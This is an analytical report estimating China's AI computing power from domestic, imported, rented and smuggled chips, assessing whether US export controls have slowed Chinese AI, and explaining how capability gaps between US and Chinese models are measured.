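Chinese companies have had more success serving models on domestic chips than training them. In a training run, thousands of chips must work in sync for weeks, and Huawei's software for this is years behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei has trained its Pangu Ultra models on Ascends, but CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) counted only two notable models that Chinese developers had trained on Chinese chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that DeepSeek was still serving most of its users on Western chips.

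There have since been signs of change. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as already serving popular models and starting to power training runs. DeepSeek's V4 reportedly supported Huawei's Ascend chips at release. The most ambitious claim comes from Meituan, a food-delivery company, which says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If those chips resembled Huawei's older 910B, which counts as about a third of an H100, they would equal about 17,000 H100s. That is enough raw speed to train a large model in weeks. Keeping 50,000 chips running together is harder, and the evidence that Meituan managed it is still mostly the company's own claim.

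### Legal purchases from American companies

ChinaTalk puts legal imports through 2025 at about 463,000 H100e, with a range of 395,000 to 570,000. Most of the estimate comes from company filings, which makes it the most reliable of the four:

| Chip | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
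| AMD chips | 35,500 | 22,000 |

Nearly all the H20s arrived before the US government began requiring licenses for them in April 2025. Nvidia sold none in China in the following quarter, Geopolitechs noted from the company's results. Washington then agreed to license the chip, but sales did not recover, because Chinese regulators banned purchases of it. They also banned the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said the ostensible aim was to promote domestic alternatives.

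Much the same happened with the H200. The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By August ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each, and several other large internet companies later got similar numbers.

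Nvidia has probably sold China around 100,000 H200s, about a tenth of what the US licenses allowed. On November 17, it announced that it had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter ending October 25, and that it had stopped shipping them. It gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At about $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s. Sales in the previous quarter were less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion data-center revenue, or fewer than 30,000 chips.

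AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) is hard to reconcile with this. It says two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. Even at $20,000 each, those chips would have cost $12 billion, several times what Nvidia has reported. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet booked most of the sales, or the sources were wrong about the number.

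Beijing has been stricter about the H200 than Washington has. Chinese companies want the chips, but the government wants them to depend less on American technology. If the Hong Kong stockpile is as large as Reuters' sources believe, releasing it would more than double the compute China has legally imported.

### Chips rented abroad

Rented chips are probably the largest of the four sources and the hardest to count. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 1,026,000 H100e abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The biggest project is a cluster that ByteDance uses with the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. The estimate comes from a simulation that picks a random size for each known project from a plausible range, adds up the sizes, and repeats this many thousands of times. ChinaTalk added a multiplier for unreported projects, which is little more than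 an educated guess. None of the four major American cloud companies would tell ChinaTalk what share of their compute serves Chinese firms.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) gives an even wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The 9 million figure is best read as a ceiling, since it would mean that Chinese customers were using more than half of the roughly 16 million H100e that US cloud companies own.

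The delay in sending data between China and the data center probably wouldn't prevent Chinese companies from using these chips for large training runs. During training, the chips exchange data with each other inside the building, and the developers in Beijing only need to send instructions and collect results. A reader made this objection in the comments on ChinaTalk, which doubts that such training is possible because of the delay. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle. The White House also says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on US chips in Thailand. McGuire called those chips "banned" in his interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, though renting them there was not necessarily illegal at the time.

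Much of this supply is now at risk because it depends on licenses under the November rule and BIS has not indicated how many it will grant.

### Smuggled chips

The best estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of the AI computing power inside China would have been smuggled in.

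The final estimate of smuggled chips combines the results of two methods. The first adds up the chips in indictments and press investigations, discounts the total for false or exaggerated allegations, and scales it up for undetected smuggling. This gives a median of 530,000 chips. The second multiplies the number of vendors selling restricted chips inside China, where the trade is legal, by each vendor's likely sales. This gives 700,000.

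The known cases add up to about 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for nearly 90% of that:

- **Supermicro:** US prosecutors accuse employees of this American server maker of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, with about 141,000 H100e. The indictment specifically traces $510 million of them to China.
- **Megaspeed:** This Singapore company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its data centers. The missing 50,000 would be worth about 111,000 H100e, and some of them may never have gone to China.

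The cases that have ended in a conviction or plea are much smaller. The plea deal in one case, involving the company Hao Global, covers 1,776 H100s that are believed to have reached China.

The total depends mostly on how much smuggling goes undetected. Known cases add up to 282,000 H100e, which implies about 350,000 overall if investigators have found 80% of the smuggling, or 2.8 million if they have found 10%. Epoch AI allows for detection rates across this range and uses 25% as its middle value, partly because investigators catch similar shares of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

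Other estimates are somewhat lower. ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e through 2025, and CNAS estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. Both later studies borrowed from the CNAS model, so the rough agreement among the estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. News can also change the estimates considerably. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public.

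Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Countries' trade records often disagree, but smuggling would produce this kind of gap. Chinese procurement records confirm smuggling on a small scale. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, used to say there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Kessler contradicted him, and court cases since then have made his claim very hard to defend.

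### The total, and how it compares with the United States

Adding the four sources gives China's position at about the end of 2025:

| Source | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Total inside China | 2,027,000 | |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
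| Total | 3,053,000 | |

ChinaTalk uses the lower smuggling estimate, so its own total is 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. In a companion article, *A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need and also got 2.8 million, though he admits that he guessed a lot. A Chinese government speech put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second) at the end of 2025. If those are 16-bit operations, of which an H100 does 0.989 petaflops, the figure equals 1.6 million H100e. That is reasonably close to the 2 million above, especially if officials missed some smuggled chips.

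Companies around the world had bought about 20 million H100e by then. Published estimates of China's share differ mainly in what they count:

- Huawei chips and legal imports: 1.16 million ÷ 20 million ≈ 6%
- All chips inside China: 2.03 million ÷ 20 million ≈ 10%
- All chips inside China plus rentals: 3.05 million ÷ 20 million ≈ 15%

The lowest share is close to Epoch AI's figure of "just over 5%" for chips owned by Chinese companies, which excludes smuggled chips. The middle share matches Epoch's later estimate from customs data, which places about 10% of the world's AI compute in China and 72% in the United States. 72% of 20 million H100e is 14.4 million, about seven times what China has at home. Even if all the chips China rents are counted as Chinese, the United States still has nearly five times as much.

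The gap has almost certainly widened in 2026. Huawei's 880,000 H100e and about 100,000 H200s would bring the stock inside China to about 3 million H100e by the end of the year, not counting chips from smugglers and smaller Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia alone will have added 23 million H100e to the world's stock. If the United States keeps getting 72% of new computing power, it will have about 31 million H100e, ten times as much as China.

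A single American company can also have more compute than any Chinese rival. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips, more than half of the compute available to all Chinese users combined.

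## Have the chip controls slowed Chinese AI?

The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers by some months. The best evidence is that these developers often run short of chips, both for research and for serving customers. The length of the delay is a rough guess, because it depends on what Chinese companies would have built with free access to Nvidia's products.

### Slower than what?

The controls slowed Chinese AI if Chinese models would be better today had BIS never restricted chips. The gap between American and Chinese models isn't enough to tell whether that is true. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that some experts put the American lead at three years or more when the controls began, and that it later shrank to months. The controls may still have slowed Chinese companies, which might have caught up completely with unlimited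 chips. A lasting American lead wouldn't show that the controls worked either, since the United States was ahead before October 2022 and its companies have more money to spend. Chinese companies have also caught up partly by distilling American models, which *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes as a way to offset the chip curbs.

A rough estimate is still possible. Nvidia said in 2023 that China and the other countries facing new restrictions had been bringing in 20 to 25% of its data-center revenue. A fifth of its 2026 output would be 4.6 million H100e, while China is getting about a million this year from Huawei and legal H200 sales. Rented and smuggled chips fill part of the hole, and Chinese companies might not have had the money for so many Nvidia chips anyway. Suppose, then, that the controls have cut their compute by a factor of two to four.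 The resulting delay is roughly:

delay in years ≈ ln(factor by which compute is lower) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by how much each one achieves, which rises as training methods improve. If developers of the best models use four times as much compute each year and better methods triple what each operation achieves, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. A developer with half as much compute as they have would then be a little over three months behind, and one with a quarter would be nearly seven months behind.

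Those growth rates are close to recent ones, but the formula is crude. It assumes that Chinese developers keep up with American methods, and it leaves out the discoveries they might have made with more experiments. It does explain why even severe controls might delay them by months rather than years, since the best models improve so quickly that developers with a quarter of the compute can still stay fairly close.

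### Signs of a compute shortage

Leaders of Chinese AI labs say openly that they are short of chips. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that the United States may have 10 to 100 times as much compute as China, according to ChinaTalk's translation, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. The low end of that range is not far from the sevenfold difference in chips located in the two countries. Lin was more worried about how his team had to use its chips. He said that American companies put a huge amount of compute into next-generation research, while serving existing customers took up the vast majority of his team's. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reported that he put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years below 20%.

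DeepSeek's technical reports contain similar complaints. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) argues that the gap between open and closed models appears to be widening, and lists too little compute for post-training (the reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training) among three causes. DeepSeek spent more than 10% of the pre-training cost on that stage for V3.2. It also attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to fewer total training operations. A company has reason to blame its hardware rather than its researchers, but DeepSeek was also admitting that its model was worse than its rivals'.

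The chip shortage is easiest to see when a new model becomes popular. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it said a lack of high-end hardware limited how many requests the Pro version could handle (EqualOcean, *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced*). The South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek expected the limit to last until Huawei shipped its new Ascend systems in quantity in the second half of the year. In July, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after releasing Kimi K3. "Our GPUs are feeling it," the company wrote (quoted in Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Many users found K3 noticeably slower than the top American models.

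American companies run short of chips too. Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised prices and limited usage by April to cope with demand. But they can order more of the best chips, while a Chinese company often has to move its model to Huawei's, which takes extra engineering. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) reports that developers have had to rewrite large parts of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, for Huawei's Ascend chips. The Ascend version still offers only some of the features available on Nvidia chips.

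Some obstacles would remain even without the controls. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told the Beijing conference that China's main hardware bottlenecks were lithography and software. He also said that business customers in the United States were more willing to pay, and that Chinese researchers preferred proven ideas to risky ones. He said they can usually reproduce a method within months once someone has shown it works, but too few try to invent new ones.

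### Delayed models

The most specific claim about delays comes from people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report from November 26. They say Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas compute. In that case, Kimi K4 would not arrive until mid-2027, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), which also cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing K3.

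If Moonshot doubled the time between its releases to twelve months, and each model was as far behind the frontier on release day as the last one, the company's average lag would grow by three months. Its lag just before each new release would grow by six months. China's overall lag would grow by less, because other Chinese developers would release models in between.

This forecast comes from unnamed insiders and assumes a complete cut-off. But BIS may grant some licenses, and data centers that already serve Chinese companies can continue without one until February 17. Moonshot also has reasons to sound worried, since it may want domestic chips from Beijing or patience from its investors. Still, a doubling is plausible for a company that trained its best model on rented American chips.

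The delay at Z.ai is weaker evidence that the chip controls have slowed Chinese AI. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of Reuters's sources said American safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay. The new chip rule took effect only on November 19, so it is unlikely to explain why the model wasn't ready that month, though it could push the release into 2027. On November 23 Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and a new design that the company says lets it perform as well as a model with 2 to 3 trillion.

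### Efficiency, domestic chips and lost sales

Critics of the controls argue that scarcity has made Chinese developers unusually good at saving compute. One example is DeepSeek's work on attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the earlier ones. Normally the model compares every new token with all the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. DeepSeek's V3.2 model uses a lightweight component to score the earlier tokens for relevance, then makes the full comparison only with the top 2,048. In a text of 128,000 tokens, this removes about 97% of the full comparisons, although the scoring still takes some work.

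*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs only 27% of the operations per token that V3.2 does, and 10% of the memory for storing earlier tokens. V4-Pro is also a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it uses only a small part of its network for each token: 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb for pre-training gives:

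6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

Ten thousand H200s could do that in about four weeks. If the model used all its parameters for every token, training would take 33 times as much compute.

Lin thought that a shortage of chips encourages this kind of work. Laboratories with plenty of GPUs sometimes waste them, he said, and have little incentive to design their algorithms and hardware systems together. But Google researchers published the modern form of mixture of experts in 2017, and American companies also save a lot of money by making models cheaper to run. Efficiency lets Chinese developers do more with the chips they have, but DeepSeek publishes its methods, so its American competitors can use them on many more chips.

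The controls have also helped Huawei find customers. Before 2022, Chinese internet companies had little reason to choose Huawei's Ascend chips, which were slower and had worse software. By 2026, DeepSeek was working closely with Huawei to make V4 run on Ascends, and shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose 10% on the day V4 was released. Gordon wrote that DeepSeek had also trained the model on Ascends, while the South China Morning Post reported that leading Chinese models still depended on American chips for training. They could both be right if DeepSeek used Ascends for only part of the training.

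*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence that export controls had hindered innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. This is weak evidence that the controls backfired, because a company that has to redesign parts it used to buy will do both even if its products get worse, and because China had already made advanced chips a priority in 2017. The American restrictions raised demand for Huawei's chips while making them harder to manufacture, and so far manufacturing has limited Huawei more than demand has. domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China's AI race* reports that demand for the newest Ascend chips may exceed what Huawei can ship.

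Nvidia has clearly lost sales. It sold about $17 billion worth of products in China in the year to January 2025, 13% of its revenue, and a few months later took the $4.5 billion charge on the H20. Nvidia argues that such losses leave less money for research and help a competitor grow. But the damage has been hard to see in its results. Its data-center business took in $89 billion in a single quarter of 2026, and as long as AI chips are scarce, other customers will buy most of what China doesn't.

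### A study of containment and open models

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) try to measure a side effect of the controls. They argue that American restrictions made open-weight models more valuable to China, because developers can run and alter such models without a foreign company's permission. They draw on Chinese policy documents, a database of open-weight releases, research papers and their authors' company affiliations, US patents, and activity on GitHub, the main website for sharing code.

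The GitHub analysis comes closest to a causal test. It counts "forks", the copies of a project that developers make in order to use or change it. Jin and colleagues compared weekly forks within five weeks of four American policy dates: the signing of the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes chip factories in the United States, in August 2022, and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Their full comparison is:

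effect = (change in China − change in US, for language-model projects) − (change in China − change in US, for other projects)

Subtracting the American change removes trends that both countries share, and subtracting the result for other software removes general trends in Chinese programming. Around the policy dates, weekly forks (copies) of language-model projects rose by 14.3 per hundred projects among developers the study classifies as Chinese, and by 1.2 among those it classifies as American.

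The study separates Chinese forks from American ones by time of day, which is unreliable. It counts a fork as Chinese if its recorded hour is 17 or earlier and as American if it is later. GitHub's public records use Universal Time. On that clock, the "Chinese" group covers 18 hours of the day, including the whole working day in Europe and India and the morning in New York. A worldwide burst of interest in language models would therefore be counted as mostly Chinese, and comparing it with other software would not correct the error. DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 rule, which is an obvious cause for such a burst.

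Jin and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers for terms such as "quantization" and "memory-efficient". After the 2022 controls, the number of Chinese papers on saving compute rose relative to the American number. But they compared numbers of papers, not shares of each country's research. Chinese AI research was growing quickly overall, so this increase could have happened without any new interest in efficiency.

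The study is more convincing about how far Chinese models have spread. American researchers mention them in papers about as often as Chinese researchers do, though US patents almost never name them. But the cause of this spread is uncertain, because Chinese companies had commercial reasons to publish their weights and the government was encouraging open-source software before the chip controls began. The study doesn't test whether the controls made Chinese models better or worse.

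### When a chip rule should show up

A chip rule takes years to have its full effect. Companies keep using the chips they own, stock up when they expect a ban, and need months to train and test each new model. DeepSeek trained the model that became R1 on H800s, which remained legal to sell to China for a year after the October 2022 rule. People who called the controls a failure in January 2025 were therefore mostly judging the first version of the rule. The December 2024 memory controls are only now starting to limit Huawei, because Chinese companies had stockpiled so much foreign HBM.

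The November 2026 rule will also take time to have an effect. If many data centers stop serving Chinese developers in February, the first models trained entirely under the new conditions will probably come out in the second half of 2027. A strong Chinese release before then would not show that the rule had failed. As *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out, chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

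A shortage of chips should limit the use of AI agents before it limits training. Pre-training takes three times as many operations per token as running a model, so running a model takes as much compute as pre-training it did once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For V4-Pro, that is about 99 trillion tokens. A million agents that each read and wrote 10 million tokens a day would process that many in about ten days, and they would need the same amount of compute again for the next ten.

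China could therefore have a model nearly as good as the best American one and still be unable to run a million copies of it. That would matter a great deal for hacking, business and AI research, but benchmarks wouldn't show it because they measure how well a model does a task, not how many copies a country can run. The chip controls mainly affect users in China, because companies elsewhere can download an open-weight Chinese model and run it on as many Nvidia chips as they can afford.

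### Tighten, sell or relax?

Anthropic and analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations and CNAS want tighter controls. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, estimated in July 2026 that the American lead was six to nine months and said it could have been a year to 18 months without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). If that is right, copying through distillation has offset much of the chip shortage. McGuire made the best case for controlling chips anyway in his Council on Foreign Relations interview. He argued that distillation replaces only part of the training process, and that although the United States probably can't stop it completely, it can still withhold the compute that Chinese companies need for the rest of training and for serving customers around the world.

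McGuire also thinks China has become more reliant on American technology, since Moonshot needed American chips to stay only six to eight months behind. Opponents reply that a complete cut-off would end this reliance and give Huawei the whole Chinese market. Anthropic has a financial stake in this debate because a DeepSeek with fewer chips is a weaker competitor. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens at its release, compared with $25 for Anthropic's model. The two think tanks don't sell chips or models, but both accept money from companies.

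Nvidia favors selling China chips that are about a generation behind. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, also argued for this in July 2025, saying the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Engineers who write programs for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, and the money they spend goes to Nvidia instead of Huawei. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told an interviewer in April 2026 that it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek's models came out on Huawei chips first.

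Huawei can currently sell about as many chips as it can make, so an H200 sold to China mostly adds to Chinese compute and takes little business from Huawei. This weakens the argument for allowing the sales. That could change if Chinese factories solve their memory problem, but Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 suggests they won't soon. Beijing would also have to stop blocking the purchases. Nvidia would gain billions of dollars a year from the sales, and the US government would get its 25% share.

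The Chinese government wants the controls relaxed, and some Western critics doubt that they are worthwhile. The best argument against the controls is that they give the United States a lead of a few months but lead China to build a chip industry that will last for decades. But China was building that industry before the controls and kept Nvidia's chips out even after Washington approved their sale, so it would probably keep building if the restrictions ended. Relaxing the controls would immediately give China much more compute. Chinese AI companies would benefit most, along with American makers of chipmaking equipment and the Southeast Asian data centers that rent to Chinese customers.

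## How is a gap between two countries' models measured?

Analysts put both countries' models on one scale of ability, then count the months between the dates each country reached a given score. The result depends on which tests make up the scale, how analysts match the models, and whether they count backward or forward in time. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, these choices have produced estimates from just over one month to more than fourteen.

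### Looking backward and forward

Most published figures are backward-looking gaps, which measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current ability. If a Chinese model released in July matches an American one released in February, the gap is five months. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current ability, so it is always a forecast.

The two differ whenever the countries improve at different speeds. Suppose that ability rises in a straight line on both sides, and that the leader is ahead by some number of points:

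backward-looking gap = lead in points ÷ leader's gain per month

forward-looking gap = lead in points ÷ follower's gain per month

If the leader is 6 points ahead and gains 1.2 points a month while the follower gains 0.8, the leader reached the follower's current score 5 months ago, but the follower will need 7.5 months to reach the leader's current score. The usual measure is the first one, which understates how far a follower is from catching up when it improves more slowly than the leader.

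Progress comes in steps because each company releases a model only every few weeks or months, and two models rarely have exactly the same score. Analysts can therefore bracket the gap by finding the leading American models that score just below and just above a Chinese model. The ages of those two models when the Chinese model was released set the limits of the gap. Analysts can also fit a trend line through each country's best models and measure how many months apart the lines reach the same score. Trend lines use more of the data and show whether the gap is growing, but they can hide a sudden change of pace.

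The measured gap also depends on the date of the comparison. Between Chinese model releases, the backward-looking gap grows by one day every day, then drops at the next release. A measurement on release day therefore favors the follower. Epoch AI avoids this by repeating the comparison for every day and averaging the results.

### From test results to one scale

Scores on a single test are a poor measure of the gap between two models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model and Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview both scored about 99% on advanced high-school mathematics problems. On a private test that involved rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. Averaging the two tests would give a gap that depends on how many easy problems they include.

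Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for school exams, deals with this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. CAISI uses the simplest version:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best explain which models solved which tasks. The models don't all have to be given the same tests, as long as there is enough overlap between the tests they are given. CAISI fitted its overall scale to results from 35 models on 15 benchmarks.

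CAISI then stretches the scale so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.)

odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) ÷ 400)

A model with a 50% chance of completing a task has odds of 1 to 1. A model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1, which is a 10 in 11 chance, or 91%. The same 400-point difference raises a 10% chance to 53%, but a 90% chance only to 99%. Two models can therefore be far apart in ability and have nearly the same score on an easy test.

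The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats each benchmark as a single item, where CAISI treats every task separately. It also gives each benchmark a slope, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

The slope sets how quickly scores rise with ability. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| Benchmark | Slope | Expected score at ECI 140 | Expected score at ECI 150 | ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% |
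|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 59% | about 35 |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 72% | about 13 |

A ten-point lead on ECI multiplies the odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML (e^0.8) and by about 8 on ARC-AGI (e^2.1). ARC-AGI is therefore better than WeirdML at separating two models close to its level of difficulty, but it provides little information about models far above or below that level. On CAISI's scale, a given lead multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, so ECI points can't be converted to CAISI points at a fixed rate.

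*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, uses the scale to track progress over periods in which individual benchmarks become too easy. Epoch AI arbitrarily set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models' scores are meaningful. When the index was launched, Epoch AI found that a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an independent evaluator. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

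To turn points into months, an analyst needs the leader's speed. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024:

gap in months ≈ 12 × lead in ECI points ÷ 14

A lead of 7 points therefore equals about six months, so small errors in the scores matter. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, which can change a model's score even when its own results haven't changed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in the data behind a May 2026 comparison and 154.6 in a later table, a difference of about seven weeks.

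A more basic objection is that models don't have a single ability, so a general score averages over fields where the gap can be very different. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends the method to give each model four separate abilities. The Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place in a contest in which people vote on web page code, with a rating of 1,679 to 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. But it solved about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, while some American models solved close to 90%.

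### The "2.7%" gap

The most widely quoted figure for the gap is a percentage difference in performance rather than a number of months. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), stated that the performance gap between the two countries had "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. Outlets including The Next Web (2026) repeated the number.

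The 2.7% gap comes from ratings on Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the lower rating.

Arena's ratings work like chess ratings. The formula is the same as CAISI's, with a rival model in place of the task:

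chance that the US model wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39 ÷ 400)) ≈ 56%

The two ratings imply only a modest lead, with the American model expected to win about five votes for every four it loses.

Expressing a lead as a percentage of the rating adds no information, because the scale has no true zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the ratings would predict the same votes, but the American lead would fall to 39 ÷ 2,464, or 1.6%. If it subtracted 1,000, the lead would rise to 8.4%. For the same reason, 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. Stanford HAI gives a 49-point lead of closed over open-weight models as 3.4% in one place and 3.3% in another, apparently because it divided by the lower rating the first time and the higher one the second.

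The Next Web also compared the 2.7% with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The earlier gaps were differences in scores on ordinary benchmarks, so the comparison greatly exaggerates how much the gap shrank. Arena's own ratings do show it shrinking, with a large American lead in 2023 and a small one from early 2025 onward.

A rating gap can be converted into a rough number of months. The leading American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, a 39-point gap equals about five months, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the gap has "effectively closed".

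Arena also measures what voters like. Many of their questions are probably easy enough for both models to answer well, which pushes the result towards 50%. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that companies can raise their ratings by testing several versions of a model on the site, or by training on conversations like those held there.

### Kimi K3 measured several ways

The commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, applied several of these methods to Kimi K3 just after its release on July 16:

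| Method | Gap in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, bracketing | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| ECI, bracketing | 4.4–5.3 |
| ECI, trend lines | 6.1 |
| ECI, forward-looking | 8.7–14.4 (central estimate 11) |

The size of the measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, combined nine evaluations into a score of 57 for K3, third behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That put K3 between Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old (1.6 months in the table), and Fable 5, which was 37 days old (1.2 months).

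On the ECI, K3 scored between two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex, released 161 days before it, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released 133 days before it. According to scaling01, K3 is strongest at agent tasks and short coding problems, which make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. K3's ECI results also covered difficult mathematics, factual recall and chess puzzles. Scaling01 prefers the ECI because its weights come from the data, and regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness. That seems fair, although a business choosing a coding assistant might care more about usefulness.

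The ECI bracket looks more precise than it is. Epoch AI had not yet published a score for K3, so scaling01 first predicted one from the Artificial Analysis result and got 158.3. When more benchmark results came in, a direct calculation gave 155.5. The difference between these two estimates is worth more than two months. Epoch AI later put K3 at 157.3, which is still between the same two OpenAI models, but with a 90% range of 154.7 to 159.7. At the bottom of that range, K3 would match American models from seven or eight months earlier. At the top, the gap would be about three to four months. (This leaves out the uncertainty in the American scores.)

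The rule for ties can matter just as much. When comparing the two countries, Epoch AI counts models within one ECI point of each other as equal. It then measures the time since the best American model was last equal to or worse than the best Chinese one. GPT-5.4 Pro is 1.2 points above K3, so it counts as better, and K3's gap on release day is the 4.4 months since GPT-5.4 Pro came out. With a margin of 1.5 points, GPT-5.4 Pro would count as equal, and the gap would be the 2.8 months since GPT-5.5 Pro came out on April 23.

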